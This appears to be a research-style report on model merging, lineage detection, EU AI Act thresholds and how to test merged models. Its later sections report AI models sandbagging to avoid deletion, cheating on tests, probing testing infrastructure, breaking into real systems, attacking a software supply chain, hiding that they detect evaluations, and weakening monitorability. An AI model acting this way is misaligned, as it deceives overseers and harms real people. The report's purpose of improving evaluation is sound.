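It also requires the shares of all the candidates, including the base model, to add up to one, which is equivalent to subtracting the base from every model before fitting. Without the subtraction, the parents' weights are so similar that very different mixtures fit almost equally well. The differences left after subtraction, called task vectors, usually point in clearly different directions when they come from separate training runs, which makes the shares much easier to determine.

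A mixture nearly always fits a little better than a single parent, even if the model is not a merge. The program therefore measures what fraction of the best single parent's error the mixture removes. This fraction is near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tuned model with an irrelevant second candidate. The program reports a merge only if the fraction is 0.30 or above.

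Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against two merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes its two parents in proportions that change from layer to layer. The recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the layers' other matrices. Monarch-7B combines three models by DARE and TIES in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it labelled this result ambiguous, because DARE's random dropping had left too much unexplained error and two of the parents had nearly the same task vector.

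### Where fingerprints fail

The program can recover a recipe only if someone gives it the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch-7B was on the list, the program gave it a share of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the program split the shares among them and gave one 0.44. It correctly did not report a merge, but the shares did not match any recipe anyone had used.

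The automatic scan can't supply the missing candidates. It flags a possible merge only if a model matches bases from two different families, but merging by formula usually combines models from one family. The scan therefore misses the most common kind of merge, which is found only if a person already suspects it and runs the second test.

The comparison also fails on models built by stacking layers. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The program also confuses heavily compressed copies with lightly fine-tuned models. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes a direct comparison of weights useless. Reordering does not change the weights' singular values, so the program can flag a model whose singular values match a base model's but whose weights do not. More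 extensive retraining may hide the match in singular values too.

Comparing weights cannot detect *distillation*, in which a model learns from another model's output. Athanor's final model, for example, learned from public data that stronger models generated, but its weights contain no copy of theirs.

### Telling parent from child

Similarity alone doesn't show which of two related models came first. The order matters because a fault introduced in a child cannot have come from its parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with a third model from the same family. The directions from a parent to two of its children are usually almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly align, with a cosine of 0.71 if the two children have moved equally far from the parent at right angles. The model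 with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

In a test with 176 models from 16 families, this rule gave the right answer in 95.3% of cases. The answer key came from Hugging Face's unverified records, so some of it may be wrong.

Evaluators who can't download the weights have to rely on the model's behaviour. Ogawa and colleagues identify a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to known texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later versions tend to inherit the increase. Their method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance in the typical family of seven models. But it needed examples of every training task and a complete set of the family's models, and it does not cover merges.

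### Predicting scores from relatives

Lineage can also help predict a model's benchmark scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used results for 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their method describes each model u by a list of numbers, m_u, and each question i by another, x_i. The predicted chance of a correct answer rises with the product of the two lists. While fitting the numbers, the method adds a penalty for every pair of parent and child, proportional to:

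‖m_parent − m_child‖²

This keeps relatives' descriptions similar unless their answers give a reason to separate them. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Method | Models from Qwen2.5-7B | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Past results with the lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Plain average of relatives' results | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Past results with model size and type, no lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

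Lineage is clearly informative, but the best method also used similarities between questions, so lineage may not explain all of that method's lead. The Qwen result comes from only 18 test models. Even a correlation of 0.719 accounts for only about half of the variation in scores.

Some abilities were easier to predict from relatives than others. Among the Qwen models, the plain average had a correlation of 0.612 on a test of multi-step reasoning but only 0.175 on following instructions. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following much more than reasoning. None of the six benchmarks measured refusals. The method is also least useful for models that behave unlike their relatives, which are the ones evaluators most need to find.

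### Who is responsible for a merged model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, broadly whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The main measure for classifying a model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. If a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10²⁵, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

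The compute used to train the weights that go into a merged model counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, so a builder can't avoid the threshold by assembling a model from parts that are already trained. But in distillation, the compute used to train the model that supplied the output does not count.

The paragraph on merging leaves open how to count a base model that the parents share. Suppose three parents each took 10²³ operations to fine-tune from a base that took 4 × 10²⁴ to train. Counting the base once gives 4.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, but counting it for each parent gives 1.23 × 10²⁵. The first reading seems more natural, since the base was trained only once.

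The European Commission considers a company that merges versions of its own model to be still working on the same model, and the company must keep the model's documentation up to date. Someone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. As an indicator of this, the Commission suggests whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The new provider then has to document only the modification, but must also meet the duties for models with systemic risk if the original model posed one.

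The European Commission's guidelines call the one-third mark indicative, so a modification below it could still count, but the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it more like a fixed rule. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines don't make clear whether several small modifications by the same person add up.

The EU AI Act won't fill most of the gaps in Hugging Face's records. Providers of free, open-source models with public weights don't have to produce the usual technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

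### Why training compute is a poor measure of a merge

Merging can add a capability with almost no new training. The guidelines estimate training compute as 6 times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion weights trained on 8 trillion tokens took about 3.4 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 1.1 × 10²³. Averaging two such models takes roughly 10¹⁰ operations, about ten trillion times fewer than that third.

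Searching for a good recipe takes more computation, but not nearly enough to reach the one-third mark. If each of the roughly one million answers in Akiba and colleagues' search was 300 tokens long, generating them took around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/20,000 of that mark. Yet the resulting merge was far better at Japanese maths than any of its parents, and a similar search by Hammoud and colleagues produced a model much less safe than any of its parents.

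Adding up the parents' training doesn't solve this. The total is hard to calculate if nobody recorded which models were the parents, and it can rise while the model gets worse, as happened when Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to their merge.

The European Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, but considers it the most suitable one for now. It is practical because developers can estimate it before training and don't have to agree on a test. It also makes some sense for the most serious risks, because merges mostly recombine skills the parent models already have. Merging a few small models is therefore unlikely to produce one that rivals the most advanced systems.

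The argument is weaker for deciding who must check a modified model. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the changes will affect systemic risk. The original provider can't foresee the effects of a merge that takes little compute either, but such a merge will usually fall below the one-third compute threshold. The more general standard, a significant change in capabilities or risk, fits merging better, but someone has to test the merged model to apply it.

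## Testing a model whose limits nobody designed

A model's lineage, its training compute and its parents' old test results can suggest where it may be weak, but the model itself still has to be tested. For a model produced by a merge, a search or an agent's training run, testers can work through six steps, each of which narrows a different gap in what they know about it.

| Step | What the tester finds out |
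|---|---|
| Compare the model with each parent on that parent's own tasks | Which inherited skills it has lost |
| Run held-out tests | How much of its score came from luck or from fitting the builder's test |
| Test skills in combination | Whether skills that work separately also work together |
| Repeat the safety tests | Whether its refusals and other safeguards survived |
| Look for behaviour nobody trained | Which faults nobody had thought to test for |
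| Retest after every change | Whether the earlier results still apply |

### Comparing the model with its parents

The tester gives the new model, each parent and the base model the same questions, with the same prompts and the same limit on answer length. A simple measure then shows how much of a parent's special skill is left:

share kept = (merged model − base model) / (parent − base model)

If the base model scores 40, the specialist 80 and the merge 60, the merge has 75% of the specialist's score but only half of the 40 points that the specialist's training added. The second figure is unreliable when the specialist barely beats the base model, because dividing by a small difference magnifies any error in the scores.

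In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) compared merged models with their parents, using 7-billion-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family. They merged the general chat model with the maths model and, separately, with the programming model, using averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES. Most merges scored between their two parents on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but they scored below both on hard competition maths, even when one parent was the maths model.

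SLERP did best in these tests, and TIES did worst, with or without DARE. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP better preserves the geometry of the weights. Another possible reason is that the maths and programming models had undergone a lot of further pretraining, which also made DARE fail in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Making many comparisons produces false alarms. If a tester checks 20 unrelated tasks and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance that the model will seem to have got worse on at least one task when nothing has changed. Retesting those tasks with new questions will rule out most of these false alarms.

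### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n unrelated questions correctly, the typical size of this error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Akiba and colleagues' weight-merged model solved 52.0% of 250 Japanese maths problems. The standard error of that score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 250), or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 58%. The model from their combined search solved 55.2%, or eight more problems. If the two models had attempted separate sets of 250 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores would have been 4.5 points, larger than the 3.2-point difference itself, and each model would have needed about 1,900 problems for that difference to be statistically significant.

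Both models attempted the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem can be more informative. Only the problems that one solved and the other failed help to rank them. A lead of eight could come from 9 wins against 1, or from 34 wins against 26. If the models were equally good, each of these problems would be like a coin toss, and a lead of at least eight for either model would occur about 2% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Readers who see only the scores, 52.0 and 55.2, cannot tell which case applies, so testers should publish the result for every problem.

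The standard error is larger when the questions are related. Suppose the 250 questions come in 50 groups of five, each about one passage of text. A model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the size of a group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and r = 0.3, it rises from 3.2 to 4.7 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's software problems may have been related in this way, since most came from a few projects.

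### Picking the best of a thousand

Akiba and colleagues' weight search tested up to 1,000 candidates on 1,069 problems. If every candidate could solve half of all such problems, each score would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best score would overstate that candidate's ability by about 5 points.

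For a fixed list of candidates, this is an upper bound on the average inflation. The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but merges of the same parents tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. If the errors have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so at r = 0.8 it falls to about 2.2 points. Real differences in quality reduce it further, because a clearly worse candidate can't win by luck.

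The calculation leaves out an opposing effect. An evolutionary search builds new candidates from earlier winners, so it can gradually adapt to the particular problems it uses. This search had little room to adapt because it could adjust only six settings, but an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code has much more.

A held-out test removes the inflation. The 250 problems in Akiba and colleagues' final test played no part in their search, so choosing among candidates did not inflate the 52.0% score, though the score is still uncertain. If a builder uses those 250 problems to choose among ten equally good recipes, they are no longer held out, and the winner's score will be up to 4.9 points too high on average. Choosing among ten candidates on a small test can therefore inflate a score as much as choosing among a thousand on a larger one. A careful builder reserves a second set of questions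 for the model that is finally released.

### What leaderboard rankings show

Song and Zheng note that merged models topped the Open LLM Leaderboard and connect this success with abilities beyond those of individual fine-tuned models. High rankings are weak evidence for such abilities, because anyone could use the public scores to choose which models to merge next. The leaderboard was in effect the fitness score for a very large evolutionary search, in which hobbyists supplied the candidates and nobody held out a test set.

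Suppose hobbyists submit 1,000 equally good merges, and each one's average score has a standard error of half a point. The top 20 scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average. A program that merges random pairs from the top 20, like the one described earlier, will then be using models that ranked highly by chance. The new merges may also score too high, because they are tested on the same questions and give many of the same answers as their parents.

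Contamination can spread in the same way. If one parent was trained on the test questions, its task vector contains changes that help it recall the answers, and a merge can keep some of those changes. The builder may never have seen the test and may believe the score is clean. Checking the model's lineage can identify the contaminated ancestor, but only if someone has recorded or discovered the contamination.

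Sigrist and Waldis's results suggest how merges perform without this kind of selection. They used benchmarks that also appear on the leaderboard, but compared a handful of merges from two pairs of parents instead of picking the winners from thousands. Their merges rarely beat both parents. They tested only one family of models, so the results don't rule out real gains in others, but they do give a reason to doubt that merging alone put so many models at the top of the leaderboard.

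A tester can measure over-tuning by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing how far the score falls. The new questions may be harder, so the tester should also give them to a model that nobody selected using the old ones, such as the starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot tests.

### Skills in combination

Merging is most attractive when it lets a model do something that requires skills from several parents. Akiba and colleagues also evolved a model that describes images in Japanese, by combining Japanese language ability with vision. It did better than earlier Japanese models of this type, including on images specific to Japanese culture. A language model without vision cannot do this task, so to find out how much the merge added, a tester would compare the merged model with the vision parent answering in Japanese.

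Scores on the separate skills also roughly predict how well a model should do when it needs both. If a model understands 90% of Japanese questions and can solve 60% of the underlying maths problems, it should solve about 54% of the problems in Japanese, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. A score of 30% would suggest that the skills interfere with each other.

A stricter comparison uses the parent models in sequence, with one translating the question and the other solving it. If this works as well as the merged model, merging is more convenient but has not created an ability that the parents lacked when used together. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments with activation oracles, merging did not produce an ability that joint training did, so testers should not assume that a combined skill will appear.

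Merging may also affect a model's internal representations differently from its abilities. Besides testing the models' answers, Sigrist and Waldis trained simple classifiers to read linguistic properties from the models' last layer, in more than 160 small tasks. The merges often did better than both parents, especially when the task concerned the structure of words or sentences, or when one parent was the maths model. The models' rankings on these tasks correlated only weakly with their rankings on the benchmarks. The merges did not necessarily have new skills, because a classifier can detect information that a model never uses in its answers. But a merge can contain more usable information than its benchmark scores suggest, and further training might draw on it.

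Combinations of skills soon become too numerous to test. Ten skills form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testing every combination with 250 questions would take over 41,000 questions. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations that matter most, such as dangerous knowledge together with willingness to share it. A parent model with expert chemistry knowledge may refuse to help with weapons, while an uncensored parent may agree but give useless answers. A merged model could have the first parent's knowledge and the second's willingness, so the tester needs to check how useful its harmful answers are as well as how often it gives them.

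### Safety tests and unexpected behaviour

The tester repeats every safety test that the parent models passed, and adds prompts that adapt to the merged model and harmless requests that it should answer. Small tests are a particular problem because serious failures may be rare. If merging raises the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 6%, a tester who uses 50 prompts will typically see one failure before merging and three afterwards, which could easily be chance. With 400 prompts, the typical counts are 8 and 24, and the difference is much less likely to be chance.

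A model can also pass every test prompt and still fail in use. If it gives no unsafe answers to n independent prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred safe answers therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% at that confidence level, but a model that answers a million similar requests a day could still fail thousands of times a day. The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test, not to topics or styles of attack that the tester left out.

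Testers can look for faults that nobody has thought of by comparing the merged model with its parents, without first deciding what counts as a fault. They can give all the models the same 10,000 varied prompts, have a program sort the answers by how much the models differ, and read the answers that differ most. This needs no answer key, but it will miss faults that the merged model shares with its parents, so testers should also read some answers at random.

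Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much the result depends on where people look. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. The scan had missed another set of transcripts from models with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

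Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is strong evidence about break-ins over the internet, but the first scan would discard most transcripts in which a model gave bad medical advice or quietly disabled a check. Few people who build merges could afford a search even a thousandth of this size.

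### Retesting after every change

Rerunning the full procedure after every merge, round of fine-tuning or edit to an agent's tools may cost too much. A builder can instead rerun a fixed set of tests each time and save the full procedure for releases.

The builder should compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one, so that small losses do not add up unnoticed. Some of the test questions should be new each time, because repeatedly choosing versions by their results on the same questions makes the test less reliable.

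Changes to the safeguards around a model also need testing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for misuse) related to chemical and biological weapons. A weekly test of the complete system, not only the model inside it, might have found the gap sooner.

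### Why a failed test does not prove inability

A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Solving a new problem without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool or an unfamiliar answer format.

The gap can be large. Better prompts alone more than doubled the base models' average score in Rank and colleagues' 2026 tests. In 2025, an agent program evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly tripled the share of software problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved.

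Repeated attempts can also reveal more of a model's abilities. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. This is enough for a user who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program or trying a password. Further training may uncover more abilities, and anyone can train a model whose weights are public.

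Some models may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. In December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* reports an experiment with models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Neither training the models not to refuse nor training them on other tasks where they were not holding back brought out the hidden ability. Models that learn to sandbag without being taught could be easier or harder to catch than these.

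A score can also be too high, so it is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did not cheat. UK AISI found that models cheat in capability tests, and its count of cheating attempts is also a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. In one test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answers before they treat a high score as proof of ability.

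### When the model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Models increasingly detect tests, and their output does not always mention it. In UK AISI tests cited by IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

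UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers more recent models. In its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a different measure for the same model, in which investigators examined its internal activity and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Because 80%, 96% and 43% measure different things, they do not form a trend.

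Suppose a model behaves badly in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.08%, but the rate for users who don't make it suspicious will be 25 times higher. If it suspects a test just as often in real use, the measured rate will be correct. Testers therefore need to know how often the model is suspicious in ordinary use and how its behaviour changes when it is. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the direction or size of this change.

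A model may also behave worse when it thinks that nothing is real, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software supply chain during a UK AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

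Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' internals, because models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that show only their answers. People who merge open models already have this access but usually lack the staff, tools and time to use it.

### Anthropic's assessment and METR's review

Even the developers with the most resources struggle to establish what their models might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. It concludes that this risk is low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

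Anthropic supports this conclusion by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm if it had. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and direct tests of the models. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could be wrong, because models may have more hidden ability or notice tests more often than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly as they grow, and some faults may appear only in circumstances nobody has tried. Few builders of merged models publish a comparable analysis.

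In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. The reviewers based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

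The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's feedback did not change their conclusions. Their judgement is therefore good evidence about how convincing Anthropic's argument was, but it isn't an independent test of the models.

METR's stated reason for agreeing is the one that testing supports least well. To argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a developer needs an upper bound on its abilities, and tests mostly provide lower bounds. Good tests can narrow the gap, but they stop being useful when models reach the top of the scale. According to ai.rud.is, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty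 and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on evidence that the models are well behaved or that monitors would catch them if they were not. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
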